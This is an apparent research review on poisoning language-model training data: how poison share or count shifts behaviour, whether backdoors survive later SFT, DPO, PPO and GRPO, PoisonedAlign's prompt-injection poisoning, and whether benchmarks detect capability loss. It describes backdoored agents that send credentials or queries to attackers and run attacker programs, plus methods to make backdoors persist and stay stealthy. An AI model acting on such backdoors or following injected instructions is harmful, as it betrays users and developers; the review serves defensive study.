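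In GPT and Llama models, harmful recommendations became more frequent as the share of poisoned data grew. The effect levelled off at about 75% poison for CT scans and X-rays but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound scans. Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than the simpler tasks in earlier studies. A higher concentration was probably also needed because each clean answer taught the opposite recommendation for the same kind of patient.

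They also used three sets of medical questions to compare GPT-4o models trained only on poisoned answers with controls trained on clean data. Each cell gives the control's score, then the poisoned model's.

| Task in the training data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
| Tests | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

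Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned models' performance as similar, but two of the drops, 3.7 points on MedMCQA for vaccines and 6.5 points on PubMedQA for drugs, are more than three times their standard error. A developer without the right control could still easily miss them. The three clean-trained models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so a score of 61.2% would hardly look suspicious.

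### Count or share?

The shares at which researchers reported an untriggered shift range from 1% to 90%.

| Study | Bad data | Clean data | Model | Share with a reported shift | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical answers | General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | About 100 |
| Bowen and colleagues | Hostility to a politician | Book excerpts | GPT-4, GPT-4o | At most 2% | At most 100 |
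| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice | Correct health advice | GPT-4o | 25% | 1,500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | GPT-4o | 75% | 4,500 |
| Ouyang, T and Jin | Wrong advice on finance, health or law | Correct advice on the same subject | GPT-4o | 90% | 5,400 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | No clear shift up to 90% | None sufficient |

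The low thresholds come from mixtures whose clean data was largely unrelated to the poison, and the high ones from mixtures whose clean examples contradicted the poison or covered the kind of question used in the test. But the studies also measured different behaviours. Bowen and colleagues tested for the bias they had trained, while the emergent misalignment studies looked for malice on unrelated subjects, which is a more demanding test.

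In the mixtures of 6,000 examples, the number of bad examples and their share of the data change together, so their effects can't be separated. Experiments that keep the number of bad examples fixed can separate them. Adding clean data greatly weakened the effect of the 100 harmful examples used by Qi and colleagues, and of the risky financial advice used by Clarke and colleagues. Neither result fits the pattern for backdoors in supervised fine-tuning, where the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

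A backdoor's success rate climbs with the number of poisoned examples and then levels off. Without a trigger, a change in the behaviour that the poisoned data trains, such as the medical recommendations, tends to rise gradually with the poisoned share of the training data. Emergent misalignment can stay near zero over a wide range of shares before it appears.

A simplified version of the persona explanation would produce such a delay. Suppose the model had to answer every prompt as one of two characters, an ordinary one that gives wrong answers with probability $a$ and a bad one that does so with probability $b$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training answers is wrong, the bad character fits the data better when

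$$\varepsilon \log\frac{b}{a} > (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

With $a = 1\%$ and $b = 90\%$, this happens once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 34%. The size of the data set multiplies both sides equally, so it cancels and only the share of bad data matters. A real model can blend the two characters, which would make the change more gradual. The early rise of the persona feature at 5% bad data suggests some blending occurs.

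Without a trigger, the share of poisoned data therefore describes the shift in behaviour better than the number of poisoned examples does, provided the share is measured against clean data relevant to the same behaviour. Where that clean data is scarce, a hundred bad examples can be enough to shift behaviour, and the poisoned share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of the risk. A sharper test would keep the bad examples fixed and separately vary the number of clean examples that answer the same kind of question and the number of unrelated clean examples.

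## Does poison survive the training stages that follow?

Most of the doses so far come from tests run immediately after the poisoned training stage. A chatbot usually goes through several more stages before release, and clean training can erase a planted behaviour, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. A dose that changes behaviour after supervised fine-tuning may therefore be too small to affect the finished model. Later training can also bring out a planted behaviour that did not show after fine-tuning.

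Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse the effect of a clean update with a first-order approximation. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works reliably, and let $g_b$ be its gradient. If the clean training loss has gradient $g_c$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one clean update changes the backdoor's loss to

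$$L_b(\theta-\eta\, g_c)\;\approx\; L_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c .$$

A backdoor fades during later training on clean data when the clean gradient $g_c$ opposes the backdoor gradient $g_b$, so that $g_b\cdot g_c$ is negative. It survives when the two gradients are unrelated. Training a model to refuse harmful requests should therefore weaken a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but may do little to one that makes it recommend a product. A backdoor also lasts longer if it starts out strong.

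### Clean preference training after poisoned fine-tuning

Sanderson and colleagues followed one planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, through successive training stages. After SFT, they trained their Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with either DPO or PPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data, then tested them on 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

After SFT with 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 90%, and the models rarely complied with requests that lacked the trigger. Clean PPO then reduced the success rate to near zero, as did clean DPO. On Qwen3 1.7B, the rate after DPO was 0% even with 4% of the refusals (180 examples) poisoned. How dangerous a given dose appears therefore depends on whether a developer tests the model after SFT or only at the end of training.

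The second conclusion holds only if the preference data is clean. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B when the attacker could poison both the SFT and DPO data. The number of pairs is an estimate based on the full Anthropic set of roughly 42,500, though the study may have used fewer.

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Total examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
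| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | About 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 430) | About 450 | 100% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | About 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | About 850 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues measure the attacker's total budget by adding the two percentages. By that measure, the attack that reached 60.8% had a larger budget (2.5%) than the attack that reached 100% (1.5%). But the percentages refer to data sets of very different sizes, and the 2.5% attack used about 150 fewer examples. Their main comparison is more reliable, because splitting a 1.5% budget between the stages worked slightly better than using it all on DPO and also took about 190 fewer examples.

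With PPO, as the reward-model results showed, the attack worked only when both stages were poisoned, and Qwen3 1.7B resisted even then.

### Additive or complementary?

Sanderson and colleagues call the two attacks additive under DPO and complementary under PPO. "Additive" here means that poisoned DPO data can succeed alone, and that poisoned SFT data reduces how much poisoned DPO data the attacker needs. The success rates do not literally add up, since SFT poison followed by clean DPO gave 0%. "Complementary" means that neither attack works without the other.

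This may be a difference of degree. In logarithms, the earlier formula for how a lead in reward $\Delta$ changes the probability of a harmful answer, from $p_0$ after SFT to $p$, becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

SFT poison raises the first term on the right, and preference poison raises the second. If the preference poison contributes 4, a model that starts at 0.1% ends at only 5%, while one that starts at 10% ends at 86%, so the attack seems to need both stages. If it contributes 9, the model that starts at 0.1% reaches 89%, and the SFT poison hardly matters. Clean preference data makes the second term negative, and a value of −6 lowers a model from 90% to 2%.

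The choice of $\beta$ also made PPO harder to poison. It was 0.3 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so the same difference in reward had a third as much effect under PPO.

These attacks used the same trigger in both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who chose different triggers without knowing about each other. They poisoned 1% of Llama's refusal examples, and either 1% of its DPO pairs or 3% of its reward-model pairs. A clean reward model then scored the answers to harmful requests. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. Both triggers together gave about the same score as the DPO trigger alone. After PPO, the effect of either trigger was negligible. The attacks therefore reinforce each other mainly when one attacker can reach both data sets or two attackers coordinate.

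The success rates count an answer as compliant if it agreed to help, even if it contained no harmful detail, so the researchers also compared reward scores. They judged stealth by the reward scores of answers to harmful requests without the trigger. They ran no general capability benchmarks, so their results do not show whether the combined attack would leave a model's other abilities intact.

### A clean stage in between

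Sanderson and colleagues infer from the combined attacks that clean alignment deactivates an SFT backdoor rather than removing it, but these experiments don't establish this. When the preference data was poisoned, the backdoor never went through clean alignment, so the poison may have kept it active rather than reactivated it.

In a better test, they trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, DPO and then PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward-model data each time. When the SFT data was poisoned and the DPO data was clean, the backdoor had largely disappeared before PPO began, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. This suggests that clean DPO did more than suppress the backdoor temporarily, although more poisoned data in the last stage might have revived it.

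A backdoor planted during DPO lasted into PPO, where answers with the trigger still scored clearly lower at the late checkpoints. Splitting the poison between SFT and DPO also produced a strong attack. All three versions of the attack used a poisoned reward model, so it is unknown whether a DPO backdoor would survive clean PPO.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues measured how backdoors decay under clean training. They gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then trained it on clean data for the remaining 995 or so updates. The trigger made the model switch to German less and less often, with the rate falling quickly at first and then more slowly. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean updates removed about the same number of percentage points.

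In longer runs by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor's initial success rate did not predict how long it would last. Three backdoors that all started near 100% success decayed differently, depending on how the researchers had spread the poison over the training batches. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which arrangement lasts longest.

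Fine-tuning could remove a backdoor almost completely, but the amount of clean data needed varied widely. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on all its poisoned examples first, about 100,000 harmless instructions then reduced its compliance with harmful requests to near zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. The comparison is rough because the models, behaviours and final success rates all differed.

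Souly and colleagues meant the German questions to imitate safety training, which teaches a model not to do something even when a user asks for it. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the rate down to almost zero, with or without general instruction tuning first. The researchers caution that this only simulates safety training, and that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic alignment.

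Further training on a small amount of clean data can leave a poisoned behaviour almost unchanged if the data does not address that behaviour. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning in 10 of 1,000 training examples so that a model would promote a product when asked about another subject. The questions and final answers stayed correct. They then fine-tuned a poisoned Qwen2.5-14B model for three more passes on 1,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate fell from 81% to 80%.

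They also applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

| Training | Attack success rate | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SFT | 60.0% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| One pass of DPO | 56.0% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| Two passes of DPO | 51.0% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

DPO lowered the attack success rate by 9 points and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 12.6 points. The loss of ability is better established because it amounts to 63 problems, while the attack test had only 100 questions, so a 9-point drop could easily be due to chance. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the preference pairs conflicted with the reasoning style the model had learned, and so weakened useful and harmful habits together. They did not run the same DPO on a model trained on clean data, so it is unclear whether the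 poison contributed to the loss.

### Agents that inherit a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues studied clean training intended to turn a model into a software-engineering agent. Their attacker supplies a model that is already poisoned, with a backdoor that made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. Their results therefore don't establish how much poisoned data an attacker would need if they controlled only part of the training data, but they do show what each later stage removes.

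| Model | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The SFT data consisted of successful work on similar coding tasks, so it taught the agent to use normal commands in situations much like those in the poisoned data. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewarded the agent for resolving software issues but did not penalise credential theft, and it barely changed the remaining backdoor. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task instead, the backdoor's success rate on the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six prompts in a hundred is too small to rule out chance.

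Zhan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could prepare a backdoor to survive clean training. Before releasing the 7B model, they trained it further to strengthen the backdoor and to bring its gradient closer to that of ordinary coding data. This preparation raised attack success after SFT from 20% to 74%, and success was 76% after reinforcement learning. They did not have access to the developer's data, although their own data came from the same public collection of coding tasks. Someone who can only contribute training examples cannot tune a model this way, but the result shows that two backdoors with similar success rates at release can differ greatly in how well they survive later training.

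### From pretraining to the finished model

Poison in pretraining data has to survive every alignment stage. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) first drew attention to backdoors that outlast safety training. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the researchers fine-tuned Claude models to show two planted behaviours, which persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. SFT was the most effective countermeasure. Zhan and colleagues add that a backdoor for writing vulnerable code stayed active under PPO.

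Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data, not from pretraining. They instead trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied clean SFT and DPO, using general conversations and Anthropic's harmlessness data.

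Three of the four attacks persisted through both stages. The first used a trigger to make models produce gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. The second made models repeat their confidential instructions, and it extracted more text than a handwritten request did in all but the smallest model. The third needed no trigger and biased models towards one option over another, such as one brand of printer over a rival. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist, though its trigger often made the models incoherent.

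This pattern fits the gradient account. Zhang and colleagues took their poison's harmful requests from the same Anthropic collection that supplied the safety training, so the clean data covered the same kind of request and taught the opposite response. Neither stage was likely to include the chosen comparisons between products or facts. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to give coherent harmful answers.

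The gibberish backdoor survived alignment even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens. A backdoor this simple can therefore survive alignment even when the amount of poisoned data is close to the minimum needed to plant it during pretraining.

Making an agent run a malicious command takes far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch, also on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when given the trigger. The most effective poison stated this rule as a fact, in documents that looked like changelogs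 or manuals, rather than demonstrating the behaviour.

The table shows results for this version of the attack, which uses a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
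| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Here, testing right after the poisoned stage would have understated the danger, because the pretrained models had not yet learned the format in which users talk to the agent. Clean SFT taught them that format, and DPO and GRPO then changed little. Individual runs varied widely around the averages, and the 1.7B model's final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Counting successes over 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt, where the 4B agent ran the command 50.9% of the time.

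With a rare string as the trigger, the 4B model's final rate was only 10.5%. Poison that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations ended lower, at 3.2% with the file paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but leave a learned belief intact. They could not measure the demonstrated behaviour properly before SFT, so the model may never have learned it.

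Lower doses left little or no backdoor behaviour. With the rare string, single runs on the 4B model gave a final rate of 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. In five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the rate was 0% after every alignment stage. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' success with 250 documents, because theirs averaged 1,680 tokens each and these about 200. Their backdoor also only had to produce gibberish, which is much easier to learn than the behaviour tested here.

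### When the reward favours the backdoor

A later stage can also turn an almost undetectable backdoor into a common behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned SFT data to teach a model to send users' questions to an attacker-controlled server. After SFT, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then ran GRPO with clean data and an honest reward.

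The server returned correct answers, so calling it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts. Qwen3-8B made no calls for the first 144 updates, but by update 300 it called the server on nearly every training prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a call rate of about 98%. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen3-8B called the server about 20% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 13%.

A rare behaviour can spread quickly under GRPO because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, and it is the one that used the server, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1.7 when two answers are correct. Hard problems therefore reinforce the backdoor most. But the model has to call the server at least occasionally for this to start. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600 updates from a model with less poison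 in its SFT data (2%), the backdoor never grew. The slightly higher SFT dose had led to nearly complete success, though a test right after SFT could hardly detect the difference.

On questions outside the training data, the rate for a version with a trigger rose from about 1% to 30% on Qwen3-8B and reached 73% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack works only if the training environment allows internet access and the server stays reachable throughout. A developer who blocks outside connections during reinforcement learning would remove the reward for calling the server.

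### Why the results disagree

Clean training removed some backdoors entirely and left others intact.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean training that followed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Help with harmful requests | PPO on harmlessness data | Over 90% | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Answer in German | 100 examples of answering in English | Over 80% | Below 30% |
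| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Send credentials to the attacker | SFT on similar coding tasks | 100% | 20% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 14B | Promote a product | SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples | 81% | 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Run the attacker's program | DPO on harmlessness data | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Call the attacker's server | GRPO that rewards correct answers | 0–0.2% | Near 100% |

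Much of the difference comes from what the clean data taught the model about the planted behaviour. The large reductions in attack success came from data that showed the model doing the opposite, or acting normally in the same situations. Attack success hardly changed when the data was unrelated to the behaviour, and it rose sharply when the reward favoured the behaviour. The name of a training stage is a poor predictor of whether poison survives it, since Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran clean DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data and got opposite results.

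The studies also differed in the amount of training. If Sanderson and colleagues used the whole Anthropic set, their DPO stage made about 2,700 updates. Hu and colleagues made about 220, with a peak learning rate one-fifth as high, so their backdoor faced a much weaker test. Similarly, Chaudhari and colleagues used 1,000 clean examples three times each, whereas the backdoor in Llama weakened after training on about 100,000 harmless instructions.

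Model size may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* and in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, and only the smallest model resisted the combined SFT and PPO attack. Among the coding agents, however, the 30B model lost as much of its backdoor during SFT as the 3B model. Clean DPO or PPO removed backdoors only in models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is weak evidence that the same training would clean a much larger model.

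## Does a poisoned model keep its general capabilities?

Developers usually retest a model after training, so poison that made it worse at ordinary tasks would attract attention even if nobody suspected an attack. Most researchers who check for such a loss report little or none. The strength of that evidence depends on how well their benchmarks can detect a loss and which model they compared the poisoned one with. Shao and colleagues' PoisonedAlign attack is a useful test case because they ran three benchmarks on both the poisoned models and controls trained on clean data.

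### Teaching a model to follow the wrong instruction

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model has to process. A user might ask for a summary of product reviews, and one review might contain an instruction to call the product bad. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction instead of the user's. Attackers often put a separator before the hidden instruction, which is text suggesting that the user's task is over. Many of these attacks already work on unpoisoned models, and PoisonedAlign makes more of them work.

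Each poisoned preference pair in PoisonedAlign joins two unrelated prompts with a separator and marks the answer to the second prompt as better than the answer to the first. This trains the model to drop one task when another follows, but it need not teach the model anything false, because both answers come from ordinary data and suit their own prompts.

Shao and colleagues used DPO to train four open chat models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8b-Instruct, Gemma-7b-it and Falcon-7b-instruct. Each training set had 1,000 clean pairs and 100 poisoned ones, except for the controls, which used only the clean pairs. The clean pairs were a random sample from either HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) or ORCA-DPO (a smaller collection from Intel).

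The test used seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each task served both as the user's request and as the injected one, which made 49 combinations with 100 prompts each. Let $a$ be the model's answer to a prompt with an injection, and let $M(a)$ measure from 0 to 1 how well it matches the correct answer to the injected task. Let $G(a)$ be 0 if the answer also deals with the user's task, even incorrectly, and 1 if it ignores that task. (For summarisation and grammar correction, $G$ can take values in between.) The two success scores are averages over the test prompts:

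$$\text{loose} = \mathbb{E}\big[M(a)\big], \qquad \text{strict} = \mathbb{E}\big[M(a)\,G(a)\big].$$

A model that completes both tasks can therefore do well on the loose score but not the strict one. The table gives each control's score, followed by the poisoned model's.

| Model | Strict, HH-RLHF | Loose, HH-RLHF | Strict, ORCA-DPO | Loose, ORCA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.27, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.45 |
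| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.37, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.71 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.22, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.56 | 0.21, 0.47 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.43, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.47 |

Every model became more vulnerable on both measures. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3's strict score rose by 0.27, but its loose score rose by only 0.11. The other 0.16 came from prompts on which the control had completed both the injected task and the user's. After poisoning, the two scores were equal, so the model almost never did both. In one combination, the user's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the injected task was to judge sentiment. The control scored 0.91 on the loose measure and 0.02 on the strict one, while the poisoned model scored 0.94 on both. Here the poison hardly changed how often the model followed the injection, but it stopped the model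 from completing the user's task as well.

A score of 0.66 also understates how often the poisoned model followed injected instructions, because $M$ measures the quality of the answer. Injected summarisation tasks scored only about 0.3 after poisoning, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. Llama-3's strict score also averaged 0.39 before any of this training, so the clean training did not contribute to the rise.

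The effect depended on what the poisoned data contained. Shao and colleagues tried two older attacks on Llama-3 at the same dose. One flipped labels, as in *RLHFPoison*, and the other replaced the injection with a fixed trigger word. Both left the strict score within 0.01 of the control's. Using the separator as the trigger, without a second instruction after it, raised the score by 0.11. The full attack also made the model more vulnerable to four other styles of injection, although the poisoned pairs contained only one style. It worked about as well when the poisoned pairs came from a different collection than the clean ones, so the attacker does not need to see the developer's data.

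Supervised fine-tuning had a smaller effect on Llama-3, whose strict score was 0.45 for the control and 0.54 with HH-RLHF poison. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers fine-tuned through Microsoft's service, went from 0.40 to 0.60 on the same data and from 0.52 to 0.69 on ORCA-DPO. In two of these four comparisons, the strict scores are 0.01 higher than the loose ones, which is impossible if both describe the same answers. Differences of 0.01 in this study therefore mean little.

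The strict score rose with the dose and levelled off beyond 10%, so the researchers chose 10% for their main experiments. The table therefore shows nearly the most that the attack can do. But they always used 1,000 clean examples, so their results can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples (10%) from the effect of their number (100). Ordinary preference data seldom contains two competing instructions in one prompt, which suggests that the number would matter more than the share, as it does for backdoors. Nobody has tested whether 100 poisoned pairs would still work among 100,000 clean ones.

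### How large a loss could the benchmarks detect?

Shao and colleagues tested the four open models on MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each cell again gives the control's score, then the poisoned model's.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 46.2%, 46.4% | 16.1%, 17.2% | 22.7%, 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 63.4%, 63.6% | 29.7%, 30.6% | 76.6%, 75.3% |
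| Gemma-7b-it | 50.8%, 51.0% | 20.9%, 20.2% | 30.3%, 30.1% |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 26.4%, 25.9% | 12.1%, 14.8% | 3.3%, 3.7% |

Most differences are below 2 points, and the researchers conclude that the attack is stealthy. They also say the poisoned models consistently did better on GPQA, but Gemma's score fell by 0.7 points. They report no benchmark scores for GPT-4o mini, so the conclusion covers only the four open models.

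A benchmark score comes from a limited number of questions, so it would vary somewhat even if the model's ability stayed the same. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times this standard error. A true loss of that size would reach significance only about half the time, and a loss must be about 2.8 times the standard error to reach it 80% of the time. The study does not state its question counts or which version of GPQA it used, so the next table assumes the standard test sets and uses Llama-3's control scores as $p$. All figures except the question counts are in percentage points.

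| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest difference that counts as real | Loss detectable four times in five | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | −1.3 |
| GPQA, main set | 448 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 | +0.9 |
| GPQA, Diamond subset | 198 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 12.9 | +0.9 |

The MMLU result is strong evidence because it is compatible with a loss of at most about 0.9 points. Llama-3's drop of about 17 questions on GSM8K could easily be due to chance, but the data also fit a real loss of up to 4.5 points. Even GPQA's main set would probably not reveal a loss of 5 points. Likewise, in another study, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen on wrong medical answers, and its largest drop, 2.5 points on GPQA, was too small to show that the model had become worse at science.

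GPQA has a second weakness here. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and three of the four models scored less than that, probably because they often failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Their scores therefore can't show whether poisoning reduced their ability. Falcon's scores are uninformative on all three benchmarks, since it scored close to chance on MMLU and solved hardly any of the mathematics problems.

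The average across the four models is a better estimate than any single comparison. The mean change was +0.03 points on MMLU, −0.15 on GSM8K and +1.0 on GPQA. If PoisonedAlign damages general ability at this dose, it lowers MMLU scores by well under 1 point on average.

Researchers could estimate the difference between the two models more precisely on the same benchmarks by comparing answers question by question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If that share is 10% on GSM8K, the standard error is 0.9 points instead of 1.6. This calculation needs the results for each question, which papers rarely publish. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating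 the training.

### Comparing with the original model can mislead

Comparing a poisoned model only with the original model mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of the training itself. Two studies separated these effects by also testing a control model trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. They used 100 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which cover two levels of school science, and from PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on agents with their hidden credential-stealing command.

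| Test | Original model | Clean-trained control | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scored 20 points below the original Llama but 25 points above the control, which had lost 45 points in training. The poison thus appears to have offset some of the loss from training. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned set was more varied. They also point out that the training data contained only free-form answers, so the models had trouble replying with the letter of an option, and part of the loss therefore reflects format rather than knowledge. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, a difference must be about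 20 points to be reliably detectable. The gain over the control on ARC-Easy is larger than that, but the gains of 13 and 11 points on the other two tests could be due to chance.

The training also increased refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, the original Llama refused 6%, the control 29% and the poisoned model 39%. Most of the increase came with the clean training, and the 10-point difference between the control and the poisoned model could be due to chance.

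The 4-billion-parameter Qwen models show the same problem on a larger set of tests. The poisoned model scored 6.6 points below the original, but the control scored 7.2 points below it, so the drop is not evidence that the poison caused damage. Comparison with the original can also make poisoning look beneficial. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 23.0% to 39.4% after poisoned training, but the control also rose to 33.8%.

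The averages are nearly equal, but scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. On the smaller model, the poisoned version scored 18.9 points above its control on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but 10.7 below it on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and 6.3 below it on MMLU. Excluding the three programming benchmarks, its average was 1.5 points below the control's. On the larger model, the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell by 7.7 points. The averages support Pallakonda and colleagues' conclusion that their attack does not show up on standard benchmarks, but the individual scores leave room for doubt.

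These differences are hard to interpret because the control was trained on only the clean half of the conversations, so it saw half as many examples and made half as many updates as the poisoned models. There was also only one control for each model size. A better control would replace the poisoned conversations with additional clean ones, and several control runs would show how much the scores vary without poison.

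Their scoring method avoids one of the problems with the Llama results. For most benchmarks, a language model judged whether each answer was right, whatever its format. When the researchers required an exact format instead, fine-tuning appeared to lower the smaller Qwen model's scores by 5 to 40 points on several benchmarks, while the judge's scores stayed stable.

Souly and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison with Pythia. They trained a model with five poisoned batches for as long as the original, which served as the control. Across eight benchmarks, the differences ranged from −1.0 to +0.6 points. The largest was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. When they reran that test on the unpoisoned model, their result differed from the published score by 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

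### Answer quality when the trigger is present

All of these benchmarks use prompts without the trigger, so they do not measure locality, meaning whether the rest of an answer stays good when the trigger is present. *PoisonBench* tests locality on three of the models it poisoned to mention one of four names. GPT-4o mini compared the models' answers to 100 prompts with the preferred answers in Anthropic's data and judged which was more helpful and which was more harmless. In a second test, it compared the poisoned models' answers with those of their clean-trained controls, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

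The table averages the results over the four names.

| Model | Attack success, points | Helpfulness win rate, control and poisoned | Harmlessness win rate, control and poisoned | More helpful than the control | More harmless than the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 63%, 69% | 64%, 65% | 54% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8b | 42.5 | 71%, 53% | 56%, 48.5% | 28% | 28.5% |
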